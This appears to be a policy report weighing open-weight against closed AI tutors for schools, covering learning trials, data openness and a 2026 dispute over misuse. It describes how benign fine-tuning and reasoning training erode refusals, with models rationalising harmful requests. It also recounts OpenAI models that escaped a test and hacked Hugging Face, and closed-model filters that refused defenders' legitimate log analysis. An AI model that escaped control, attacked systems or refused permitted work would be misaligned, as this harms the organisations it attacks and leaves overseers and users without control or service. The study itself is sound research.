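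Pupils can get round a closed tutor too, by opening an ordinary chatbot in another tab. In the Turkish classrooms, a teacher and a member of the research staff watched for this, which nobody does during homework. A supplier could also copy the tutor's instructions into an open-weight model's prompt in an afternoon, although somebody would still have to write a solution and a list of likely mistakes for every problem. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a study of AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, similarly suggests that AI's educational value may depend less on the model than on the teaching design and rules around it.

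Developers can also try to train the restraint into the weights, so that it remains when someone downloads the model. *SHAPE* (2026) tests whether tutors keep teaching when someone tries to trick them into giving the solution. One of the tutors was EduChat-R1, a school model fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen3. The 8-billion-parameter version replied mostly in Chinese when it kept teaching and consistently in English when it gave the solution. The researchers suspect this is because its fine-tuning data was mainly Chinese. So training can probably teach a model to withhold answers, but a bilingual pupil may only need to switch languages to get them.

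### Trials since 2023

Ordinary chatbots do not always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the sessions allowed AI and provided ChatGPT without special restrictions. Students in those sessions scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later.

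The results may differ from Turkey's because the students asked for different things. Among those who used AI, 61% used it mainly to explain things, and only 9% mainly to do the work. The few who had it write their essays got better marks at first, but not on the essay they wrote without it a week later. Students chose how to use the tool, so this comparison can't prove that their choice caused the difference, but it does fit the Turkish logs. A fifteen-year-old with a page of graded exercises also has more reason to ask for answers than an undergraduate volunteer who knows a test is coming.

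The best evidence on open-weight tutors comes from adults. For *StudentBench* (2026), Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues recruited 2,383 people, with a median age of 21, to prepare for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test. Each participant spent an hour with a human tutor, an AI tutor or unrelated videos, and took a test before and after, with new questions the second time. Two of the AI tutors were open-weight models with reasoning switched on.

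| Hour spent with | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human tutor | 14.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google, open-weight) | 13.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot, open-weight) | 12.2 |
| Unrelated videos | 7.8 |

The open-weight tutors added about five points, or a little over one more correct answer out of 27. Gemma's replies, lesson plan and practice problems cost about seven cents per session. The trial found no reliable differences among the 12 AI tutors it compared, which ranged from small models to some of the most expensive closed ones.

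That is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a cheap tutor on open weights. But Northcutt and colleagues had no group that only worked through practice problems, so some of the gain may come from the practice. They also tested people the same day and left out participants who hardly used the AI tutor. A school would have to teach such pupils too, though including these participants barely changed the average.

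Trials with schoolchildren have so far used closed models or have not isolated the model's effect. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the LearnLM Team, Google and Eedi report on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. After a mistake, some got written hints, and others chatted with a human tutor or with LearnLM, Google's teaching model. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the pupil saw it. The LearnLM group answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for human tutors alone and 56.2% for written hints. The lead over human tutors could easily be chance, because the estimated difference ranges from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better.

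The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with tiny changes or none, and a later review found five factual errors and nothing harmful. They stepped in most often because the model kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience. The same weights might have done worse without that supervision, so even this result reflects both the model and the tutors.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a larger trial in Taipei, which enrolled 1,047 students from ten high schools and analysed 770 of them. All the students had the same chatbot, and only the order of the practice problems differed, so the trial can't show the chatbot's effect.

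In their November 2026 review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford found 42 studies of AI tools for students that were strong enough to show cause and effect, up from 14 in March. Most of the new ones took place outside schools. Results for tools designed to support learning were mixed, and none of the research showed whether gains last. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) found many studies that rate a tutor's teaching but far fewer that measure what people learn from it. School science has had little attention, according to *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which describes randomised trials of a tutor for GCSE biology, chemistry and physics.

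No published trial appears to have given schoolchildren an open-weight tutor and then tested them without it. Youdao and the OmniEdu team do not appear to have published one for their own models either. Another team fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B to make students more likely to answer the next question correctly, but it tested the tutor on simulated students. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) names this as the work's biggest limitation and says the team could not recruit enough real students.

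### When harmless training weakens refusals

A model released with open weights keeps the refusals its developers trained into it, but people can accidentally weaken them while adapting the model into a tutor.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with two models that are now old, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned both on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions and answers, and gave each model 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The share rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

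The closed model worsened more, even though customers could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's service. The danger therefore comes from adapting a model, whether or not its weights are public. However, OpenAI can mix safety examples into every customer's training data and test the result before anyone uses it, while Meta can't do this for someone training a copy of Llama at home. Mixing in 250 to 1,000 safety examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to about 20%, which was still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

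In Qi and colleagues' example of how this could go wrong, a company with a chatbot for high-school students trusts the original model's safeguards and never checks whether they survived. Mathematics may be an especially risky subject to train on. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning the same Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OmniEdu also trained on, weakened its safeguards. It cites another in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats weakened safeguards the most.

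These experiments do not show that OmniEdu is unsafe, since it started from much newer models and was trained on more varied data. But none of the nine benchmarks its developers ran tested safety, so their results do not show whether it is safe.

#### Reasoning models

The effect can be much larger when the training teaches a model to reason. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, gave 313 harmful requests to open-weight reasoning models and to the models they were built from. The original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time. After training on mathematics, code or similar material, they did so between 60% and 95% of the time. One series of reasoning models had been trained on only 1,000 examples. The models tested had between 0.6 billion and 32 billion weights and included members of DeepSeek's R1-distilled family, from which Youdao took its starting model.

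The chains of thought partly explain why the models complied. In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the model recognised that the request was harmful, then invented an innocent reason for it, such as that the user might be a security professional or was writing a story. The models still classified at least 95% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly, so they had kept the ability to recognise harmful requests but stopped acting on it.

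These rates can't be compared with those of Qi and colleagues, because Yong and Bach also counted milder harm. They also cut the chain of thought off at 500 tokens, and a model allowed to reason for longer might behave differently. But an increase from under 5% to over 60% is too large for these details to explain. I expect weak refusals in Confucius3-Math, which Youdao gave no safety training, until someone shows otherwise.

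Researchers disagree about why safeguards are so fragile. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises work suggesting that safety training may mostly change the first few words of a reply, or may depend on a small share of the weights, either of which later training could easily disturb. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, propose that the model can still detect harmful content, but that this detection no longer controls its output. In their experiments, training on 100 harmless examples could be enough to cause this failure, while general usefulness fell only slightly. A developer who tested only the new tutor's mathematics would therefore see almost no sign of the problem.

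If the knowledge is still there, restoring the refusals should take little training, and that seems to be the case. Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restored them. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training of one 7-billion-weight model, which then refused over 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. Qi and colleagues got a far weaker result from hundreds of examples in 2023, perhaps because the new examples show how to reason through a request. Few developers of school tutors would find it hard to add 50 examples, but they would have to know that the examples were needed.

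### Questions from children

Most safety tests cover crime, weapons or hatred, so a model can pass them and still be unsuitable for a nine-year-old. *MinorBench* (2025) gave six models requests that are unsuitable for children. Without an instruction about child safety, most of the models refused fewer than 10% of these requests. An explicit instruction sharply raised the refusal rate of nearly every model, but reasoning models, including a distilled version of R1, still refused less often than the others. A supplier therefore can't assume that an instruction that restrained GPT-4 in a Turkish classroom will restrain a reasoning model equally well.

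Refusing is often the wrong response to a child. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, wrote questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask and scored the answers against criteria from developmental psychology. A hint that the speaker was a child improved scores by between 9% and 47%, depending on the model and setting, and stating the age improved them by a further 10% to 30%. So the company or school that sets up a tutor can improve its answers considerably just by telling the model who is using it. In longer conversations, quality sometimes fell by almost a point on a five-point scale, and it also varied with the language and country.

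Closed models have these problems as well. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao and Afroogh, 2025) tested open-weight and closed models, including Llama, DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Claude, on 200 prompts designed to draw out unsafe answers to children and teenagers, and reported critical safety deficiencies.

Other researchers have built tests specifically for tutoring. *SafeTutors* (2026) covers 48 risks in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and includes nearly as many long conversations as single questions. *Unified defense for large language models against jailbreak and fine-tuning attacks* (2025) pairs safe and unsafe requests in five educational settings, and adds a defence that looks for signs of harm in the model's internal calculations. Only someone with access to those calculations can install such a defence, which in practice means the developer or someone who has the weights.

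### A fixed copy or a maintained service

Defenders of open release can use all this to support their case. A school or its supplier can run the child-safety tests on its own copy of a model, add instructions and safety examples, and keep the version that passes. Arif and colleagues trained their own model, KIDLlama, to answer children safely, so adapting a model can also improve its safeguards.

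A closed service gives the school no such control. For example, by the time the results of the British trial of LearnLM came out, Google had built the tutor's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, and the LearnLM Team advised anyone repeating the study to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini may well be better, but a head teacher who read about the trial and wanted the tutor it had tested could not count on getting it.

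Schools that depend on a supplier can also lose their say over whether to use AI at all. Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* (2026), reports that Google told American school districts they would lose access to its search engine if they opted out of its AI features. Contracts can help protect schools. Microsoft has accepted terms written by a teachers' union that ban training on pupils' data and let districts end the agreement and seek damages if the company breaks them. About two dozen districts have shown interest. The terms Keierleber describes do not include a promise to keep the model unchanged, but a district could ask for one.

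The case for open weights assumes a careful school with technical staff, but most schools would depend on a supplier. The seven model cards from small developers discussed earlier suggest that some suppliers check little. A closed provider with a safety team may protect an ordinary school better, even though a skilled school could do more with the weights.

### Evidence that could settle it

An inexpensive study could settle part of this question by running the same child-safety tests on the adapted tutors that schools use and on the original models. The tests should cover both the complete product and the weights alone, since a good deployment layer might make up for lost refusals. Accidental damage would be much less of a worry if most products were as safe as the originals. If most had become less safe without anyone noticing, the fact that a careful school could have repaired them would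 be little help.

To learn about teaching, researchers would need to repeat the Turkish design with a current open-weight tutor, a closed service and ordinary practice, and hold the exam weeks later. Both tutors should give hints and withhold answers, or the trial would again measure the effect of their instructions. The trial would need to last a full school year and record every change to either product. A drop in safety or exam results after an unannounced update would support the people who want fixed copies. If schools using the open-weight tutor ended the year with its instructions missing and known faults unrepaired, the critics would have the stronger case.

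Such a trial would have to be large. Bastani and colleagues had about fifty classes and could measure GPT Base's effect on exam scores only to within about 4 points. The gap between two well-designed tutors is probably smaller than that. Halving the margin of error would take roughly four times as many classes.

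## Apertus and K2-V2: publishing the training data as well as the weights

Confucius3-Math and OmniEdu both descend from Alibaba models whose training data are private, so nobody outside Alibaba can trace an inherited fault to its source. Two university-led projects have published their training data along with the weights. Apertus comes from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. K2-V2 comes from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in the United Arab Emirates. Both are general models, but a developer could build a school tutor on either.

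### What the Apertus team published

The first version of Apertus came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, the team released the weights, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the code, and documentation of the datasets. The European Open Source AI Index's *Apertus* records that version's data, weights and code as available. It records a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper and a ready-made package for the program Ollama as missing, but an auditor could still search the data without them.

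Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied sites' January 2025 preferences to older copies of the web too. If a newspaper had blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team also removed its articles from 2015 crawls.

The team removed personal information and toxic text from the training data, and it chose a training method that discourages the model from reproducing that data word for word. Models are normally trained to predict every token in a passage. The "Goldfish" method skips some of the tokens, so the model is never trained to predict the whole passage. This suppressed word-for-word recall even of texts that appeared 128 times in training.

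Opt-outs are harder to respect for pictures, which the team added in version 1.5, released in July 2026. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team dropped sites known to have opted out, which removed about 2% of MINT-1T, a large collection of web pages with images. Keeping only sites covered by the robots.txt database would have removed about 96%, so the remaining data may well include sites that have opted out but are missing from the database. The team could not check some other image collections because they do not record which page a picture came from.

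A person whose details got past the filters can ask for their removal. According to Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the team responds by updating its filters and publishing new weights at least twice a year, and advises users to download them every six months. But version 1.5 continues the training of version 1.0, so a better filter does not remove what version 1.0 already learned. A school that doesn't download the update also keeps the old weights. Users must give an email address to get the weights, so the team can at least tell them about updates.

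### Reasoning as a switch and as a foundation

Apertus 1.0 has no reasoning mode. Version 1.5 works as a reasoning model when users turn on its "thinking" setting, which is off by default. The team fine-tuned it on worked solutions and then used reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming.

K2-V2, released in December 2025, has 70 billion weights. MBZUAI's *K2* (2025) reports that its developers began preparing it for reasoning between pretraining and fine-tuning, by training it on more than 250 million mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. A short round of fine-tuning then taught it to reason at low, medium or high effort. In January 2026, MBZUAI and its partners released K2 Think V2, a dedicated reasoning model built on K2-V2. MBZUAI (2026) describes K2 Think V2 as open from the pretraining data to the evaluation.

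The Apertus team compared its models with K2 Think V2. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 8B, off | Apertus 1.5 8B, on | Apertus 1.5 70B, off | Apertus 1.5 70B, on | K2 Think V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 78.5 | 85.7 | 85.0 | 86.4 | **89.8** |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 51.2 | 71.4 | 64.0 | 73.6 | **90.2** |
| AIME 2025 (school contest) | 8.3 | 23.8 | 7.0 | 21.7 | **74.6** |

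Thinking helps Apertus a good deal, especially the smaller model, which then does about as well as the larger one on these tests. The 70-billion-weight version still solves only six or seven of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. K2 Think V2 solves about 22, and Confucius3-Math, with a fifth as many weights, solved about 21 in Youdao's own test. Apertus also can't use tools such as a calculator while thinking is on, which would limit a maths tutor built on it.

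In MBZUAI's tests, K2-V2 answered safely or refused appropriately about 86% of the time, but its chain of thought sometimes contained unsafe material that the final answer left out. A supplier to schools would have to decide whether pupils should see the chain of thought. The model also refused some harmless questions, including "How to kill a python program", which a pupil could easily ask in a computing lesson.

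The K2-V2 team releases:

- the final weights and checkpoints from the middle stage of training;
- the pretraining data, about 12 trillion tokens, most of it from a collection called TxT360;
- TxT360-Midas, the data for the middle stage, including the worked mathematics solutions;
- TxT360-3efforts, the fine-tuning data for the three levels of effort;
- the training code, settings and logs, and the code for the evaluations.

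MBZUAI's definition of "360-open" allows a developer to publish an exact description of the pretraining data instead of the data themselves, but in *K2-V2* (2025), the Institute of Foundation Models promises to publish the complete training data for the K2-V2 model.

Neither project is fully open. K2-V2's pretraining collection includes about 950 billion words of questions and answers that another company's model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, generated from web documents. Apertus 1.5 learned which answers people prefer from ratings by Alibaba's Qwen models. Outsiders can't trace this material back any further, as with the Qwen-generated problems in Instella.

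### What searchable data make possible

Researchers who had only Qwen2.5's weights tested for contamination by checking whether the model could complete half a question. With the training data, they can look for the question directly:

1. Get each dataset in the version the developer used. The Apertus team lists these versions with their licences.
2. Search for the exact wording of the test question.
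3. Search again for close matches, since a copy may have different numbers, punctuation or language.
4. Check whether the answer appears beside the question, and at which stage of training the model saw it.
5. Drop the question from the test, or treat the score as unreliable.

The Apertus team found the first problem of AIME 2026 in DAPO-Math-17k, a set of mathematics problems published in 2025 that it had used in one training experiment. Comparing dates alone would have missed the overlap. The team left the problem out of its score. It also stopped treating LEXam, a set of law-exam questions, as an independent test of Apertus 1.5, because part of it was in the training data.

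Tracing a mistake takes more work. Suppose a tutor built on Apertus tells a class that Swiss women gained the federal vote in 1959. In fact, male voters rejected the proposal that year and accepted it in 1971. A researcher can search the data for pages about the 1959 vote to see whether they give the wrong date or the model has confused two correct ones. Testing the saved checkpoints would show roughly when the error appeared during training. To prove that particular pages caused it, the researcher would have to retrain the model without them and check whether the error disappeared. With the weights alone, a researcher could measure only how strongly the model favours 1959.

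Searching the training data may also fail to explain a model's behavior. Apertus 1.5 sometimes claims that another company created it, mostly in less widely used languages, which version 1.0 did not do. Xu and colleagues checked the data used after pretraining and found nothing that gave the model another company's identity. They now suspect AI-written text on the web or worked solutions generated by other models, since a model can pick up another model's traits from text that never mentions that model.

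The checkpoints also helped explain why the 8-billion-weight version refuses too many harmless requests. Given a set of mostly harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, it refused 3.6% after fine-tuning and 81.5% by the end of training. The team published a checkpoint from each stage, so anyone can confirm that most of the increase came when the model trained on preferred answers. A supplier whose history tutor refuses to discuss a massacre would know which stage to redo.

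Rebuilding a model without one of its sources is possible but costly, and the cost depends on when the source entered training. For example, the Apertus team added a collection of Swiss court rulings only in the third stage of training for version 1.5. To remove it from the 8-billion-weight version, a developer would go back to a checkpoint from before that stage, delete the collection, and repeat everything that followed. The third stage and the later training on long documents took about 68,000 chip-hours, or roughly $135,000 at $2 an hour, and fine-tuning would add to that. To remove a source used from the beginning, the developer would have to restart training from scratch. Pretraining Apertus 1.0 used about 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, more than 100 times as much as the third stage and long-document training of the smaller model.

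Deleting a named dataset doesn't guarantee that its contents are gone, because some of the same rulings may also be in the general legal collections the team used earlier. Most schools will never do any of this themselves, but they would benefit if a university or regulator did it once and published the result.

### The case for public models

Xu and colleagues open their report by describing language models as infrastructure. In EPFL's announcement, Joshua Tan, who leads a public access service for such models, calls Apertus proof that AI can be public infrastructure "like highways, water, or electricity".

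The argument for education is that schools and universities will come to depend on these models, and so will need them to be available to everyone, reliable, and answerable to the public. A handful of companies now control the best models and can raise prices, change the product or withdraw it. On this view, public institutions should build models themselves and publish everything, so that no school has to rely on a company's goodwill. The Swiss team adds that universities need to build models to train people who understand them.

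Avoiding dependence on a company's service is a weaker argument for a public model than it seems, because a school can already do that by downloading Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, at no cost to the taxpayer. A public model has to offer something more, such as data that outsiders can search, support for languages that companies neglect, or an assurance that new versions will keep coming. It also has to be good enough to use, and models become outdated far faster than public infrastructure such as roads.

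### Apertus after a year

The Apertus team's own tests show how far behind the model is. These scores are percentages with thinking turned off.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 88.1 | 89.5 | **90.5** |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 75.1 | 85.0 | 89.0 | **96.3** | **96.3** |
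| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 85.8 | 89.6 | **96.4** |
| Global-MMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 77.7 | 83.0 | **84.7** |
| SwitzerlandQA (questions about Switzerland) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 71.2 | 74.3 | **77.8** |

Apertus improved on every test, but Gemma and Qwen beat it with fewer than half as many weights, even on questions about Switzerland. Contamination of their training data might explain part of their lead on the older tests, but only Google and Alibaba can check. Contamination is unlikely to explain most of the lead, because K2-V2, whose training data are public, also beats Apertus on every test.

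Factual accuracy is a bigger obstacle for schools. On a set of short factual questions, the larger Apertus 1.5 answered 60% incorrectly, answered 23% correctly, and declined to answer the rest. Version 1.0 had answered 54% incorrectly. A supplier could give the model a textbook to consult, but somebody would have to test whether its answers follow the textbook.

Apertus does best with languages. Its 8-billion-parameter version scored within 0.6 points of Gemma 4 31B on a 100-point quality measure when translating between German, French, Italian and English. It also followed instructions better than every other model of its size that the team tested.

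Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) reports more than four million downloads, at least 70 known deployments and over 100 adapted versions. One user may download the model many times, so the deployments are a better guide to its use. They include work on a model for South-East Asian languages and on medical models at EPFL. CSCS has also opened a service that lets Swiss academics use Apertus 1.5. These are research uses, and neither Ibrahim nor CSCS describes a deployment in a school. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) lists tutoring among the things people might build with the new version, but gives no example.

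Two Swiss companies that have used Apertus disagree about whether it is ready. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city and has not used it for any client. Liip's main complaint is that answers sometimes go beyond the sources the model was given, although the agency says version 1.5 is better. Artificialy, a company in Ticino that works extensively with Apertus, often prefers it for translating between Switzerland's national languages. But Federico Magnolfi, who heads language processing at Artificialy, estimates that version 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

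Some of that gap arises because the project uses only data it can publish, which rules out material that its competitors use. Money and computing time matter too. The Swiss team trained the larger version 1.5 on half as many tokens as it had planned, to free the supercomputer for the next Apertus. Openness alone can't explain the whole gap, since K2-V2 also publishes its data and does much better.

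After a year, Apertus supports the infrastructure argument in translation and in research into how models learn. But a school has little reason to choose it over Gemma or Qwen for teaching mathematics or answering factual questions.

### Keeping pupils' data on site

Local hosting means running a model on computers that the school, district or university controls. A pupil's question travels over the school network to the institution's server, where the model produces the reply. The conversation stays on the institution's disks, and the institution decides how long to keep it. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* points out that a small enough model can run on each pupil's own device, so that no data leaves it.

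Pupils' privacy depends on where the model runs, so an open licence is not enough to protect it. Public AI offers a free Apertus 1.5 chat that needs no login, but a pupil who uses it is sending text to someone else's server. Even a locally hosted tutor sends data out if it searches the web. Local hosting also does not stop a careless administrator from leaving the chat logs open to the whole staff.

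The 8-billion-weight version of Apertus takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on the kind of 24-gigabyte consumer card that Youdao used. The larger version takes up 132 gigabytes, and the model card's example spreads it over four processors. OnPrem.ai, one of 15 organisations that tried the models before release, compressed it to 49 gibibytes, small enough for a single 96-gigabyte processor. CSCS (2026) announced Apertus Mini, a set of 16 smaller models for weaker machines. Compression brought back refusals in Perplexity's retrained R1, so a school should test any compressed version it plans to use.

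Staff are harder to find. Someone has to build or buy the interface, control who can log in, apply security updates, and retest the tutor with each new set of weights. When Apertus 1.5 came out, the standard programs for running such models did not support it, so users had to install the team's modified versions. Few primary schools employ anyone who could do this work. A district or canton could run one server for all its schools, which would spread the cost and still keep the data under public control.

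The canton of Ticino similarly uses Apertus in an in-house service that translates sensitive government documents without a commercial provider. According to Artificialy, the migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in several languages and needs both accuracy and confidentiality. A school that writes to parents in four languages about a child's special needs has much the same problem. The example shows that a public body can run Apertus itself, but not how good the translations are, because neither CSCS nor Ibrahim gives error rates for the service.

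A contract with a closed provider can offer much of the same protection as a local server. Besides terms like those Microsoft accepted from the teachers' union, it can require storage in a particular country, set deletion dates and give the school a right to inspect. If a school has no technical staff and students only want help with fractions, where the conversations reveal little, such a contract would probably serve as well as a local server, and the provider may be better at keeping intruders out.

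But the pupils' words still pass through the provider's machines, where a breach or a court order could expose them, and a school may not find out for months that the provider has broken a promise. That risk is harder to accept for counselling notes or reports on a child's disability. A school could keep those on a local server and use a contracted service for everything else, as long as staff and pupils know which tool to use for each.

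## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: the 2026 dispute over misuse

A school that runs a model on its own server keeps its pupils' conversations away from the developer, but the same privacy can help a criminal plan an attack. This trade-off became a public dispute in the summer of 2026, after Chinese companies released open-weight models that came close to the best closed ones. People argued mostly about hacking and little about schools, but the resulting rules could decide which models schools may use.

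### From Kimi K3 to the industry letter

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early demonstrations might overstate how reliably the model did real work, and that nobody outside the company could yet inspect it. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is about 200 times as many as Confucius3-Math.

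Also on 16 July, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. Perrigo (2026) recounts in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that the intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from an internal test. Four days later, the Trump administration was reported to be considering a ban on the leading Chinese models.

American officials took different positions. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, championed open weights. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, treated Chinese distillation of American models as intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models held to the same standards as American ones, but Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models.

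On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. Anthropic did not sign, and on 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that Anthropic published.

### Where the two sides differ

Both sides oppose a blanket ban. Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He adds that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace.

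| Subject | Signatories of the letter | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Universities, startups and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own | Agrees |
| Competition | Rivalry among developers, chip makers and cloud companies lowers costs | Agrees, at least for some uses |
| Control | Customers keep their own data, adapt the model and avoid dependence on one provider | Agrees, but developers can't withdraw the weights and can hardly monitor their use |
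| Safeguards | Outside researchers can find weaknesses and develop protections | Doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop |
| Defence | Defenders need models as capable as the attackers' | Thinks broad access may well help attackers more |
| Government action | Pay for shared computing, data and tests, and avoid premature restrictions | Test all sufficiently capable models before release, restrict chip sales to China and stop large-scale distillation |

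Access, competition and control matter most to a school, and Amodei largely concedes the signatories' points about them. The earlier cases also support these points. Liang and colleagues could not have built OmniEdu without Alibaba's weights, and Perplexity could not have retrained R1 without DeepSeek's. No school or university is among the signatories, who mention classrooms only once, in a list of places that AI should reach.

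The letter's argument about competition also has a political side. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Her argument is similar to the Swiss team's case for Apertus as a public model, and it holds even if a closed model is cheaper and works better.

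The main disagreement is about defence. Amodei argues that attackers could have a large advantage even if defenders had the same AI, and his main example is biology. A capable model might help someone turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus fairly quickly. Defenders would still have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, which took a long time for Covid-19 even with the American emergency programme.

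Software may be different, because a defender can often repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders have more people and computing power than attackers and can check their own software before releasing it. A skilled team of attackers could already break into almost any organisation, so AI adds less to that team's abilities.

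But Saxe also accepts that attackers can strip the safety training from an open-weight model, and that they are unlikely to rely on closed services where staff watch for them. Those points favour giving defenders generous access to closed models, which Saxe also recommends, more than they favour publishing the weights of the most capable models. Saxe still wants American companies to release more of those weights, partly because abandoning that market would be risky.

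Amodei's proposal also has a weakness, because an American test can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model that fails it. He acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would cooperate at least on biological weapons because it shares America's interest in preventing them.

### What each side sells

Nvidia sells chips, so it gains whenever another organisation runs its own model. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position. Several signatories appeared in the earlier cases. Featherless hosts Confucius3-Math, Perplexity adapted R1, and AMD sells chips and released Instella.

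Anthropic sells access to closed models, and a free rival limits what it can charge. Sacks and other critics say that greater scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei denies that protecting American AI companies has ever been the aim. The testing he proposes would also apply to Anthropic's models, but a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. Anthropic's models could also pass partly because of filters and monitoring that an open-weight developer cannot impose on users.

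Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the companies' positions, because Google and OpenAI signed the letter although they sell mostly closed models. OpenAI had also warned policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, while its spokesperson said that China's advances were "not an argument against openness". Since almost everybody in the dispute has something to sell, independent tests are better evidence than either side's statements.

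### The Hugging Face incident

When Nvidia launched an alliance for open-source security tools on 27 July, it cited the break-in at Hugging Face as evidence that defenders need AI they can inspect and run themselves. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) gives a more careful account of what the company's staff did.

1. A monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts noticed the intrusion.
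2. To find out what the intruder had done, staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading models through commercial services.
3. The providers' filters blocked the requests, because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell a defender from an attacker.
4. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. They finished in hours a job that usually takes days.

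According to Perrigo's article, Hugging Face credited the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with detecting the intrusion, but in the company's own account the model only analysed the logs. Hugging Face does not name the models that refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The incident supports the signatories' claim about control. Hugging Face had an urgent and legitimate need that the closed services did not meet. Because the company ran the model itself, the passwords and keys in the log also stayed in-house. A school district investigating a break-in could be blocked by the same filters, and its logs might contain pupils' records.

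The incident is weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because GLM-5.2 would have complied with an intruder's requests just as readily. Closed providers could also solve much of the problem by giving verified defenders a version with fewer filters, as Anthropic did with its Mythos Preview model. Verification takes time, though, and a company under attack may have only hours. Hugging Face advises having a suitable model ready in advance and adds that the incident is no argument against safety measures on hosted models.

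The attackers were unreleased OpenAI models. Keeping their weights private did not prevent the break-in, so the incident is not evidence that open release causes attacks.

### Screening, accounts and refusals

A closed provider has several chances to stop someone who wants help with a crime. Anthropic, for instance, screens requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can close the user's account. If a new form of misuse appears, the provider can change its filters for everyone the same day.

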